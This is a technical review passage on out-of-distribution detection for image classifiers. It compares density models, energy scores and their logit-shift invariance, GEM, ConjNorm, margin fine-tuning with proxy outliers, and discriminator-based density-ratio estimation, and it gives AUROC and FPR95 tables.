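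Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the high likelihoods of house numbers to estimation errors in the model. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws, so the exact p_in should be zero for house numbers and would separate them perfectly from CIFAR-10 images. They find it implausible that the two distributions overlap, partly because a wrong model could then detect outliers better than the exact one. For example, a model whose density is proportional to p_in(x)/p_out(x) would rank inputs optimally. But the wrong model's advantage only restates the lemma and also occurs in the narrow-spike example, so it is weak evidence about photographs.

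Their explanation is better supported by how small the error can be. Suppose Glow's figures are exact for both collections, and a model of CIFAR-10 is perfect except that it gives 0.1% of its probability to house numbers. Each CIFAR-10 image then has its density multiplied by 0.999, a loss of about 0.001 bits over the whole image, which no test on held-out data would reveal. A house-number image takes about 10 bits more than under a model of house numbers, which raises the figure for house numbers only from 2.057 to 2.060 bits per dimension. The figure for CIFAR-10 images is 3.464, so the model still makes house numbers look far more likely.

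The same arithmetic applies to exact densities, however. If one CIFAR-10 draw in 1,000 were a house number, a perfect model would rank the images in the same wrong order. The gap between 2.057 and 3.464 is about 4,300 bits per image, so house numbers would have the higher density unless their true frequency were below about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's argument therefore holds only if house numbers are effectively impossible under p_in, not just very rare.

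Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, doubt that assumption, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive everywhere. But a positive density can be far too small to matter. If a house number differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph by 50 levels (on a scale of 0 to 255) at some colour value, noise with a standard deviation of one level multiplies the density by about e⁻¹²⁵⁰ for that value alone. Based on the figures above, a reduction by a factor of more than about 2.7 per value would be enough to give house numbers a lower density than the photographs.

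Other work describes how models go wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at zero, a point highly untypical of the data. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training images. This would explain why flows assign high likelihood to smooth images of almost anything.

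Estimation error is the more convincing explanation for house numbers, but near outliers may well overlap with the known data. For example, a customer can type the same few words to ask about a supported banking service or an unsupported one, in which case even an exact p_in would be well above zero for the outlier.

### Exact densities and the choice of coordinates

The main argument of Le Lan and Dinh requires no estimation error. It extends the earlier example of recording eˣ instead of x to any increasing function, y = f(x). The probability of landing in a short interval does not depend on how one labels its ends, so p_Y(y) dy = p_X(x) dx, and since dy = f′(x) dx,

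p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / f′(x)

The density falls where f stretches the axis and rises where f squeezes it. One can therefore produce any ranking at all. Pick a positive score s(x), bounded away from zero, and define

f(x) = ∫ p_X(t) / s(t) dt, with the integral running up to x

Then f′(x) = p_X(x)/s(x), so the density in the new coordinate is s(x). If s(x) = 1 for every x, f is the cumulative distribution function and the new density is uniform, so all inputs get the same score. In several dimensions, the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, replaces f′. Le Lan and Dinh show that changing a single coordinate of a long vector is enough.

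The density ratio survives any such change, because f′(x) cancels just as eˣ did.

Le Lan and Dinh also construct a picture from random pixels in which white pixels are rare and dark ones common. Dark pixels are more common because dark shades fill a far larger volume of colour space, but the density is the same for both. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a perfect density score would be the same for both.

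This argument has a limit that matters for the dispute over house numbers. Zero divided by f′(x) is still zero, so no smooth change of coordinates can make an impossible input look likely. Le Lan and Dinh therefore assume that p_in is positive everywhere. If the known data and the outliers never overlap, an exact density works in every coordinate system, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath are right to blame the model. The existence of misleading coordinates also doesn't prove that pixels are among them. The argument does show that, wherever there is overlap, a density score depends on a choice of representation that its user has to defend.

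In-distribution density gives the same ranking as the ratio if the coordinate is chosen suitably. Let the new coordinate be f(x), where f is the cumulative distribution function of the outliers, so that f′(x) = p_out(x). The outliers are uniform in this coordinate, and the in-distribution density is p_in(x)/p_out(x), which is 1/r(x). Järve and colleagues hypothesise that a transformation to uniform outliers always exists, and f is such a transformation in one dimension. Constructing f requires p_out, so a developer who chooses a representation because density works well there has in effect made an assumption about the outliers.

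### Density in a classifier's features

Järve and colleagues respond to the failures in pixel space by estimating the density of classifier features instead. They took ResNet-18 image classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark, computed the features that each passes to its final layer, and trained a diffusion model on those features. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training data. Following the learned denoising backwards, from a feature vector to a noise vector, lets one compute the log-density of the features to any desired accuracy. The study compares this density with six leading post-hoc detectors that use the same classifiers. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the density, for two simpler scores on the same features, and for the density of the noise vector alone, which leaves out the volume term.

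| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 87.3 | 91.7 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 52.2 | 63.8 |
| Density of the noise vector | 89.4 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Single Gaussian | 69.2 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 93.2 |

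The diffusion density avoids the failure on house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it detects them with an AUROC of 93.3%, slightly above the 92.7% of the nearest-neighbour distance. The diffusion model also clearly outperforms the single Gaussian on the two CIFAR collections, which supports the view that better density estimates make better detectors.

ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes, is a serious exception. There, the diffusion density is close to chance on near outliers and does worse than the single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small, or trained too briefly, to capture 200 classes. That is plausible, because another score from the same diffusion model, which compares its denoising errors under the classifier's five most probable classes, reached 80.9% on the near outliers. The exception also shows that a good density score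 can take a lot of compute. The diffusion model took almost 19 hours to train on a graphics processor, and its density still ranked outliers worse than the Gaussian, which took under a minute on a laptop chip.

The good CIFAR results do not isolate the contribution of density estimation. The classifier's features already separate its classes, and the nearest-neighbour distance, itself a rough density estimate, does at least as well on average with no training of its own. The study does refute the claim that likelihoods from deep generative models are useless for detection, and it suggests that the representation matters at least as much as the density model.

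### Gradients, noise vectors and diffusion paths

Others keep the generative model but score something other than its density. One option is the length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the input, which *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes as a measure of typicality. This gradient changes with the coordinates, just as density does. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, use the gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ instead, taking one score from each layer l of a Glow network:

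S_l(x) = log ‖∇_θ(l) log p(x; θ)‖²

A large value means that the layer would have to change a lot to fit the input. For a fixed model, this score does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Recording y = f(x) instead of x subtracts log f′(x) from the log-density, but that term does not contain θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero.

Montazeran and Köthe found that partly trained models usually detected outliers at least as well as fully trained ones, with near-perfect AUROC on almost all pairs of image collections. Some of these tests scored batches of five images at a time, which is easier than judging a single image. The finding complicates the estimation-error account, since a model that fits the known data less well can evidently be the better detector when the score is not its density.

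Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, detect outliers using the noise vector to which a flow maps each image. For an in-distribution image, the vector's 3,072 entries should resemble independent draws from N(0, 1). One statistic measures how far their distribution departs from the normal curve, and another detects regular patterns among them. The detector ranks each statistic against its values on in-distribution images and uses the higher rank as its score. In tests across image collections, the detector consistently beat raw likelihood and two corrected versions of it.

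A version of the coordinate argument still applies to this method. Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible map can swap an inlier with an outlier and leave the overall distribution unchanged. For example, a rotation leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged but can turn a visibly patterned noise vector into one with no pattern. The success of Bomatter and colleagues therefore depends on the particular map their flow learns, which seems to leave visible patterns in the outliers they tried.

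Energy-based models learn an energy, which is an unnormalised negative log-density. Ranking images by energy is therefore the same as ranking them by the model's density, so there is no theoretical reason to expect an improvement over density. Li and colleagues compare two such models, IGEBM and VAEBM, with scores based on diffusion paths. Their own method, UFCOD, adds increasing amounts of noise to an image and records the noise that a diffusion model predicts at each level. This prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-density at that level. UFCOD computes two sums, one of the squared lengths of the predictions and one of the squared changes between successive levels. Li and colleagues call these sums energies, but neither is an unnormalised negative log-density. The outlier score is a smoothed distance from the image's pair of sums to those of roughly 100 in-distribution images.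 An earlier method, DiffPath, also measures how fast a diffusion path changes and how sharply it bends.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the AUROC figures in per cent are:

| Score | House numbers | Faces | Textures | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 4.6 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 55.5 |
| IGEBM energy | 58.1 | 53.9 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| VAEBM energy | 69.5 | 26.0 | 68.5 | 48.0 |
| DiffPath | 91.0 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 59.0 |
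| UFCOD | 95.1 | 96.5 | 88.3 | 54.7 |

Li and colleagues also report averages over twelve pairs of datasets, 93.7% for UFCOD and 58.0% for likelihood, but the comparison favors their method. In eight of the pairs, the known data are house numbers or faces, while the rival models had been trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood's AUROC is 4.6% when CIFAR-10 is the known data and 95.4% when the roles are reversed. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the same model had scored both cases.

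Image preparation can affect results as much as the choice of score. Bomatter and colleagues note that in DiffPath's original experiments, enlarging the smaller images, which blurs them, gave an AUROC of 99.9% for CIFAR-10 against faces, while shrinking the larger ones gave 50.2%. Li and colleagues report 89.7% for the same method and pair of datasets.

On far outliers, the diffusion paths avoid the worst failures of raw likelihood and learned energies. Every score in the table is close to chance on CIFAR-100, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10. The diffusion density of Järve and colleagues reached 86.5% on that pair, using features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's labels.

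## The case for a classifier's energy score

The diffusion density of Järve and colleagues made use of a classifier's features, but it needed a second model that took almost 19 hours to train. The energy score avoids that expense by reading a density directly from the classifier's logits f_c(x):

S_energy(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

A banking query with logits of 9, 9 and 1 has an energy score of −9.69, and an off-topic one with logits of 3, 1 and 0 has a score of −3.17, so the off-topic query looks more like an outlier. The energy score is always close to the maximum-logit score, lower by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The case for preferring the energy score is mainly theoretical and rests on the claim that it estimates −log p_in(x) up to a constant.

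### Logits as an unnormalised density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from the fact that any positive function with a finite integral becomes a density once one divides it by that integral. They apply this to the exponentials of the logits, taken as a function of the input and the class together:

p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z,  Z = ∫ Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) dx

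Summing over the classes gives a density for the input alone:

p(x) = Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) / Z = exp(−S_energy(x)) / Z

Dividing the first density by the second cancels Z and gives the usual softmax probabilities. Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by the energy score is the same as ranking them by this p(x).

The algebra works for any classifier with a finite Z, but it does not show that p(x) resembles p_in(x). Grathwohl and colleagues train the network on log p(x) as well as on the class labels, rather than assume that ordinary training produces this resemblance. They call the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Each training step lowers the energy of real images and raises that of images sampled from the model. To draw a sample, they start from an image and repeatedly step towards lower energy, adding a little random noise each time. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*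 (2026), which uses the same model, notes that such steps tend to move an arbitrary image towards regions where the model assigns higher density.

JEM is hard to train. Sustek (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, reports that the sampler often produces poor samples, so training needs careful tuning and frequent restarts.

### The 2020 results

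Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to leave out the density training and take the energy score from an ordinary classifier. They gave two reasons to expect it to follow density. The first concerns the cross-entropy loss for an input with label y:

−log p(y | x) = −f_y(x) + log Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

Training raises the logit of the correct class on in-distribution data. That logit usually dominates the sum in the energy score, so Liu and colleagues conclude that training lowers the energy of in-distribution data overall.

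Their second reason is an identity that links the energy score to the maximum softmax probability:

log max_c p(c | x) = max_c f_c(x) + S_energy(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy score, so the two terms on the right partly cancel and the softmax probability loses information. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energy scores differed much more clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11. The identity shows that the two scores can rank inputs differently, but not that either one follows density.

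For their experiments they trained a WideResNet, a standard image classifier, on each of three collections. They tested each classifier on six sets of outliers, mostly textures, house numbers and scenes. These averages helped to make energy a standard baseline (all in per cent):

| Known data | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 90.9 | 91.9 |
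| CIFAR-100 | 80.4 | 73.6 | 75.5 | 79.6 |
| House numbers | 22.5 | 13.8 | 96.3 | 97.2 |

Even then, the improvement was inconsistent. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, FPR95 on textures fell from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC also fell, from 88.5% to 85.2%. Energy therefore detected more textures at the usual threshold but separated them from CIFAR-10 less well over all thresholds combined.

JEM provides a test of whether density explains these results, because its logits were trained as a density. The AUROC figures below are in per cent and use CIFAR-10 as the known data. The first three rows are from Grathwohl and colleagues, and the last is from Liu and colleagues.

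| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM, maximum softmax probability | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| Ordinary classifier, maximum softmax probability | 93 | 85 | 62 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 91 | 87 | 78 |

JEM's density does worse than the energy of an ordinary classifier on all three sets, and worse than JEM's own softmax probability. If the energy score worked because it measured density, JEM's density should do at least as well as the energy score. The comparison is not decisive, because the two studies used different networks and JEM may be a poor density model, but it gives little support to the density explanation.

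### The same classifier with any energy

A more basic objection is that the training loss does not determine the energy. Take any function a(x) and add its value to all the logits of input x. The class probabilities stay the same, because the common factor cancels:

exp(f_c(x) + a(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x) + a(x)) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The cross-entropy loss depends only on these probabilities, so it does not change either. But the energy score becomes

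−log Σ_c exp(f_c(x) + a(x)) = S_energy(x) − a(x)

In the example from Liu and colleagues, adding 5 to every logit for the house number image would lower its energy score from −7.11 to −12.11, below that of the CIFAR-10 image, but leave its top probability at 0.99. More generally, for any function g(x), adding a(x) = S_energy(x) − g(x) to every logit produces a classifier with the same predictions, the same loss and an energy score of exactly g(x). Here g(x) could be −log p_in(x) or something unrelated to density.

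Grathwohl and colleagues described the shift as an extra degree of freedom in the logits. JEM needs a second training objective because of this freedom.

An ordinary final layer can produce some of these shifts. It computes f_c(x) = w_c·z + b_c from the features z, so adding the same vector v to every class's weights adds v·z to every logit. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked numerically that such shifts, combined with changes of the feature coordinates, leave the class probabilities of a random ten-class layer unchanged. Over 100 versions of the layer and 1,000 inputs, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

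### One training step

The loss could still favour low energy on familiar inputs in practice, as Liu and colleagues argue. One can check by following a small gradient step. Write p_c for p(c | x). The derivative of the loss with respect to f_c is p_c for each wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one. A step of size η therefore raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers each of the others by ηp_c. The derivative of log Σ_c exp(f_c) with respect to f_c is p_c, so to first order the step changes the log-sum-exp by

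η [p_y(1 − p_y) − Σ_{c≠y} p_c²] = η [p_y − Σ_c p_c²]

Suppose the class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whose squares add up to 0.54. If the first class is correct, the log-sum-exp rises by 0.16η and the energy score falls by the same amount. If the second or third is correct, the log-sum-exp drops by 0.34η or 0.44η. When the classifier is calibrated, these classes are correct 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the average change is

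0.7 × 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.34 − 0.1 × 0.44 = 0

The same holds for any set of probabilities, because p_y then averages Σ_c p_c². So for a calibrated classifier, minimizing the loss does not lower the energy on average, to first order, however many training examples lie near x.

However, classifiers are often not calibrated on their own training data. If a network classifies nearly every training example correctly while its predicted probabilities are still at 0.7, almost every training step lowers the energy. Training then lowers the energy of the training data, as Liu and colleagues say, but it does so because accuracy exceeds confidence. A rare input that is easy to classify can end up with the same energy as a common one.

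### The final layer and the optimiser

This calculation assumes the logits at each input can change independently of those at other inputs. In a real network all inputs share the same weights, which restricts the energies it can learn. This is especially clear in the final layer. *The Z-loss* (2016) points out that the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero. The gradients of the class weights w_c therefore also sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of those weights. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls the sum towards zero. The average logit f̄(x) then hardly varies from one input to another.

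That has a surprising consequence. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and averaging over the K classes gives

S_energy(x) = (1/K) Σ_c log p(c | x) − f̄(x)

If f̄(x) is constant, the energy score ranks inputs by their average log-probability over the classes, which depends only on the softmax output. Any advantage over the maximum softmax probability must then come from the small probabilities of the unlikely classes, which the maximum leaves out, rather than from information about density that the softmax has discarded.

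The restriction can also select the wrong energy. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider classes that follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. In one dimension, let two equally common classes follow N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1). The quadratic logits −½(x − 2)² and −½(x + 2)² give the correct class probabilities. Adding the shift a(x) = x²/2 to both gives the linear logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which produce the same probabilities. A linear layer can produce only the linear pair, whose weights, 2 and −2, sum to zero.

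| x | p_in(x) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score, linear logits | Energy score, quadratic logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.5000 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0000 | −18.00 | 32.00 |

With linear logits, an input of 10 has much lower energy than an input of 2, the centre of a class, so it looks far more familiar even though in-distribution inputs almost never reach 10. Liu and colleagues criticise softmax confidence because it can be arbitrarily high far from the training data. The example shows that energy can have the same fault, and it keeps falling as the input moves further out, whereas the softmax probability cannot exceed 1.

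Energy often works on images, perhaps because unfamiliar images activate the learned features only weakly. The logits w_c·z + b_c then lie closer together, which raises the energy score. This would be a useful regularity of trained networks, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, and it could differ between architectures.

### Gaussian-mixture energy and ConjNorm

Morteza and Li repair the score by replacing the logits with quadratic ones. They assume that the features z of each class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and a covariance Σ shared by all classes, and that all classes are equally common. Their score, GEM, is

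S_GEM(x) = −log Σ_c exp(−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

Under these assumptions it equals −log p_in(z) plus a constant, so it ranks inputs by the density of their features. Morteza and Li call a threshold on p_in the ideal classifier, and they prove GEM optimal in the sense that it matches this classifier. As with any density score, whether thresholding p_in is the best rule depends on the outliers.

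GEM is also very close to the Mahalanobis score, which uses only the nearest class mean. Half the squared distance to that mean exceeds the GEM score by at most log K, or 4.6 for 100 classes. In the reported tests, the two performed almost identically, with an FPR95 of 57.0% for both on CIFAR-100. So any gain from GEM over plain energy comes from measuring distance in feature space, and summing over the classes adds almost nothing.

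Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CONJNORM*, object that the Gaussian assumption is too strict, which fits the normality test that features failed in the work of Sun and colleagues. They write the density of each class as

p(z | c) = g(z, c) / Φ(c),  Φ(c) = ∫ g(z, c) dz

The energy score uses g(z, c) = exp(f_c) and leaves out Φ(c), so Peng and colleagues argue that it follows density only if Φ(c) is the same for every class. Even then, exp(f_c) must have the shape of the class density, which the loss does not ensure.

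Their method, ConjNorm, assumes that each class follows an exponential-family distribution, a broad group that includes the Gaussian. It sets g(z, c) = exp(−d(z, μ_c)), where d is a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance built from a convex function φ:

d(z, μ) = φ(z) − φ(μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ ∇φ(μ),  φ(z) = ½ ‖z‖_q²

With q = 2 this is half the squared Euclidean distance. Peng and colleagues tune the exponent, and FPR95 on both CIFAR datasets was lowest with q between 1.5 and 2. They estimate Φ(c) from a random tenth of the training features, divide each g(z, c) by that estimate, and add up the results.

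The table gives average FPR95 in per cent. The WideResNet rows are from Morteza and Li and the others from Peng and colleagues.

| Known data and network | Softmax | Energy | GEM | ConjNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.0 | 33.0 | 37.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.4 | 73.6 | 57.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 48.7 | 26.6 | 29.6 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 80.1 | 68.5 | 49.3 | 28.3 |
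| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 73.5 | 62.4 | 59.4 | 37.0 |

GEM is much better than plain energy on CIFAR-100 but has a higher FPR95 on CIFAR-10. ConjNorm is better than both throughout, though its advantage is smaller on outliers that resemble the known data. On four such sets, with CIFAR-100 as the known data, its average FPR95 was 78.1%, compared with 83.8% for plain energy.

These results do not show that ConjNorm recovers the density. Its theorem gives the class density as exp(−d(z, μ_c) − h(z)), where h(z) is the same for every class but can vary with the input. Peng and colleagues treat h(z) as a constant and drop it. If it were constant, Φ(c) would be the same for every class and would not need estimating. A classifier's loss does not constrain a term that depends on the input but not on the class, so ConjNorm replaces one unverified assumption about that term with another. The estimate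 of Φ(c) is also flawed. The sampled features follow p_in and do not spread evenly over feature space, so averaging over them measures how well g fits the training data, not the integral of g. ConjNorm is probably better understood as a well-tuned feature distance with a correction for each class.

### Training the energy with proxy outliers

Liu and colleagues also proposed to control the energy directly. They fine-tune the classifier with an extra loss, which pushes the energy of in-distribution data below a margin m_in and that of proxy outliers above a higher margin m_out:

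L = E_in[max(0, S_energy(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − S_energy(x))²]

E_in and E_out are averages over the two groups. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus 0.1 times L. With a large collection of web images as proxies, the best margins for CIFAR-10 were −23 and −5.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out which energy minimises this loss. Because the two groups have equal weight, an input x counts as in-distribution with probability p(in | x) = 1/(1 + r(x)), where r(x) is the density ratio for the proxies. Write s for the energy score at x. For s between the margins, the expected loss at x is proportional to

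p(in | x) (s − m_in)² + [1 − p(in | x)] (m_out − s)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = p(in | x) m_in + [1 − p(in | x)] m_out = m_out − (m_out − m_in) p(in | x)

The best energy score is therefore a linear function of p(in | x). With the CIFAR-10 margins it is −5 − 18 p(in | x):

| Density ratio r(x) | p(in given x) | Best energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | −21.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −14.0 |
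| 10 | 0.09 | −6.6 |

For CIFAR-100, the best margins were −27 and −5, which would change the middle score to −16. The ranking does not depend on the margins as long as m_in is the lower one.

In theory, the network can reach this energy without losing any classification accuracy. The proof starts with logits that give the correct class probabilities, then shifts them all by whatever a(x) brings the energy to its target. Ordinary training leaves this shift free, which is why it doesn't determine a density here and why the extra loss can set the energy. After fine-tuning, the score is no longer meant to estimate p_in. In the limit, it ranks inputs by the density ratio, exactly as a discriminator trained on the same proxies would.

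Fine-tuning lowered the average FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100. These gains are evidence for training with outliers, which other classifiers also do, but they do not show whether plain energy estimates density. They also depend on how well the proxies represent the real outliers. Where the proxies have no density, p(in | x) is 1 and every energy at or below m_in is equally good, so the loss does not rank inputs there.

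### Plain energy on recent benchmarks

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested plain energy on four ImageNet classifiers, of which ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks and ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers. The table also includes GEN, a generalised entropy of the class probabilities. The figures are percentages and give equal weight to near and far outliers. FPR95 here treats outliers as the positive class, so it is a false-alarm rate.

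| Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | AUROC, GEN | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | FPR95, GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 50.5 |
| RegNet | 87.1 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 46.7 | 38.1 | 32.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8 | 70.7 | 83.8 | 66.8 | 89.3 | 51.5 |
| Swin-T | 81.5 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 60.1 | 79.5 | 48.1 |

Energy still beats the maximum softmax probability on the convolutional networks, but it is clearly worse on the transformers. Averaged over all four, its AUROC is 80.7%, against 82.3% for the softmax. If energy reliably followed density, it would be unlikely to vary so much among competent classifiers of the same images. The logit shift allows this variation, since two networks can give the same class probabilities but have entirely different energies. The optimiser may be part of the cause, though Gursoy and Mansard did not test this. Developers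 often train transformers with adaptive methods that scale the step for each weight separately, so the sum of the class weights can drift.

GEN outperforms the energy score on every network tested. It uses only the class probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change its score. This suggests that most of energy's gain over the maximum softmax probability was already available from the softmax output.

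TriScore combines energy with two other signals. One estimates how small a change in the features would close the gap between the top class and its rivals, and the other measures how much flipping or cropping the image changes the class probabilities. Before computing the energy, TriScore subtracts each class's average logit on in-distribution images. This removes constant offsets between classes, but not a shift that varies with the input. TriScore then puts the three signals on a common scale and gives more weight to those that are unusually high for that image. Its average AUROC over the four networks was 82.7%, only slightly above the softmax and below GEN's 86.2%. But on photographs altered to make the classifier fail, it had the highest average AUROC on every network, ranging from 62.1% to 72.0%, compared with 54.6% to 70.3% for plain energy.

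Energy can also improve a feature-based score. In *Energy-Aware NECO*, Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026) scored each pixel in a small set of driving scenes by its energy and by how far its features lie from the main directions of the known data. The AUROC was 81.7% for energy alone, 82.8% for the feature score alone, and 85.4% for a weighted sum of the two. The logits therefore held some information that this feature score missed, but energy does not have to be a density to produce such a gain.

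## The case for training a classifier against sample outliers

Liu and colleagues' margin loss uses proxy outliers to make a classifier's energy follow the density ratio. A developer who has proxy outliers can also get the ratio more directly, by training a discriminator to distinguish them from in-distribution inputs and calculating the ratio from its output.

### From a discriminator's output to the density ratio

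Let a share π of the training examples be proxies, with density p_out(x), and let q(x) be the probability of "in-distribution" that the discriminator assigns to x. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the input x contributes on average

−(1 − π) p_in(x) log q(x) − π p_out(x) log[1 − q(x)]

Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives

(1 − π) p_in(x) / q(x) = π p_out(x) / [1 − q(x)]

and rearranging gives the ratio:

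r(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) = [(1 − π)/π] · [1 − q(x)]/q(x)

If half the training examples are proxies, an output of 0.2 means a ratio of 4. With two proxies for every in-distribution example, it means a ratio of 2. The developer chooses π when assembling the training set, and the choice does not affect the ranking.

Bitterwolf and colleagues state in Lemma 2 that p_in(x)/p_out(x) ranks inputs in the same order as p_in(x)/[p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)], where λ is the number of outliers per in-distribution input. The main text misprints the first term of the denominator as p_out instead of p_in, but the appendix has the correct version. The misprinted lemma is still true, but only because its right-hand side is the original ratio divided by 1 + λ, which is unrelated to a discriminator.

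The argument for discrimination is that it is easier than modelling two densities. In the narrow-spike example, log r(x) is log 10 − 49.5x², so a discriminator given x² as input needs to learn only two numbers. A generative model of photographs must learn how neighbouring pixels vary together. This is much the same in all photographs, so it mostly cancels in the ratio, and a discriminator can ignore whatever the two groups share.

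The approach predates its use with deep networks. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) describes a version that needs no proxies. It compares a clean dataset with an evaluation dataset that may contain the outliers themselves. If a share a of the evaluation data are outliers, then

p_eval(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − a) + a · r(x)

This score rises with r(x), so it ranks inputs exactly as the ratio for the real outliers would. But the developer has to collect a batch of new inputs before judging any of them, and when outliers are rare, they score barely higher than other inputs. With a at 1%, an input with a ratio of 10 scores 1.09, while one with a ratio of 1 scores 1.00.

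### Class ratio estimation

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* applies the discriminator to images and gives the ratio a second interpretation, as part of an energy-based model:

p_in(x) = p_base(x) · s(x) / Z

Here p_base is a broad base distribution, s(x) is a positive score, and Z is again the normalising constant. The energy −log s(x) measures how far the known data depart from the base. Rearranging shows that s(x) is proportional to p_in(x)/p_base(x), the inverse of the density ratio with the base as proxy. The base is meant to account for what all images of some general kind have in common, so that s(x) captures what is specific to the known data, such as the objects they show. But the equation holds for any base that is positive wherever p_in is, so the choice of base determines whether s(x) captures objects or something less useful.

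The study tried two bases. One consists of training images that have been cropped and enlarged, which keeps local texture but disturbs the objects. The other consists of 300,000 small web images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, with images from the CIFAR classes removed.

Both versions also mix the training images into the base. If these images make up a fraction a of the base, p_base(x)/p_in(x) equals a + (1 − a) r(x), which preserves the ranking for the same reason as with the evaluation dataset. The mixing limits the discriminator's confidence. Pooling CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with the 300,000 web images makes a equal to 1/7, so p_in(x)/p_base(x) cannot exceed 7. An optimal discriminator trained on equal numbers from each side then never assigns "in-distribution" a probability above 7/8.

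A further adjustment adds Gaussian noise to every image, so that both densities are positive everywhere and the ratio always exists. Both the in-distribution images and the outliers need the noise, because a discriminator could otherwise tell them apart by detecting it. Adding noise made AUROC markedly more stable over 1,000 rounds of training.

The table gives AUROC in per cent. The last column gives results for scoring images by the ratio of the densities that two PixelCNN generative models assign them, one trained on the known data and the other on the web images.

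| Known data | Outliers | Discriminator, cropped base | Discriminator, web base | Two generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.0 | 98.2 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54.7 | 85.9 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 37.0 | 97.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 98.2 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 47.7 | 64.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 95.0 | 83.8 | 87.6 |

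With the web images as its base, the discriminator beats the pair of generative models in four of the six cases, and by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. That near-outlier result is impressive for a method that uses no class labels, but the web images were unusually suitable proxies because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, the CIFAR images themselves came from the Tiny Images collection. With the cropped base, the discriminator is much less reliable, and it does worse than chance on scenes when CIFAR-10 is the known data.

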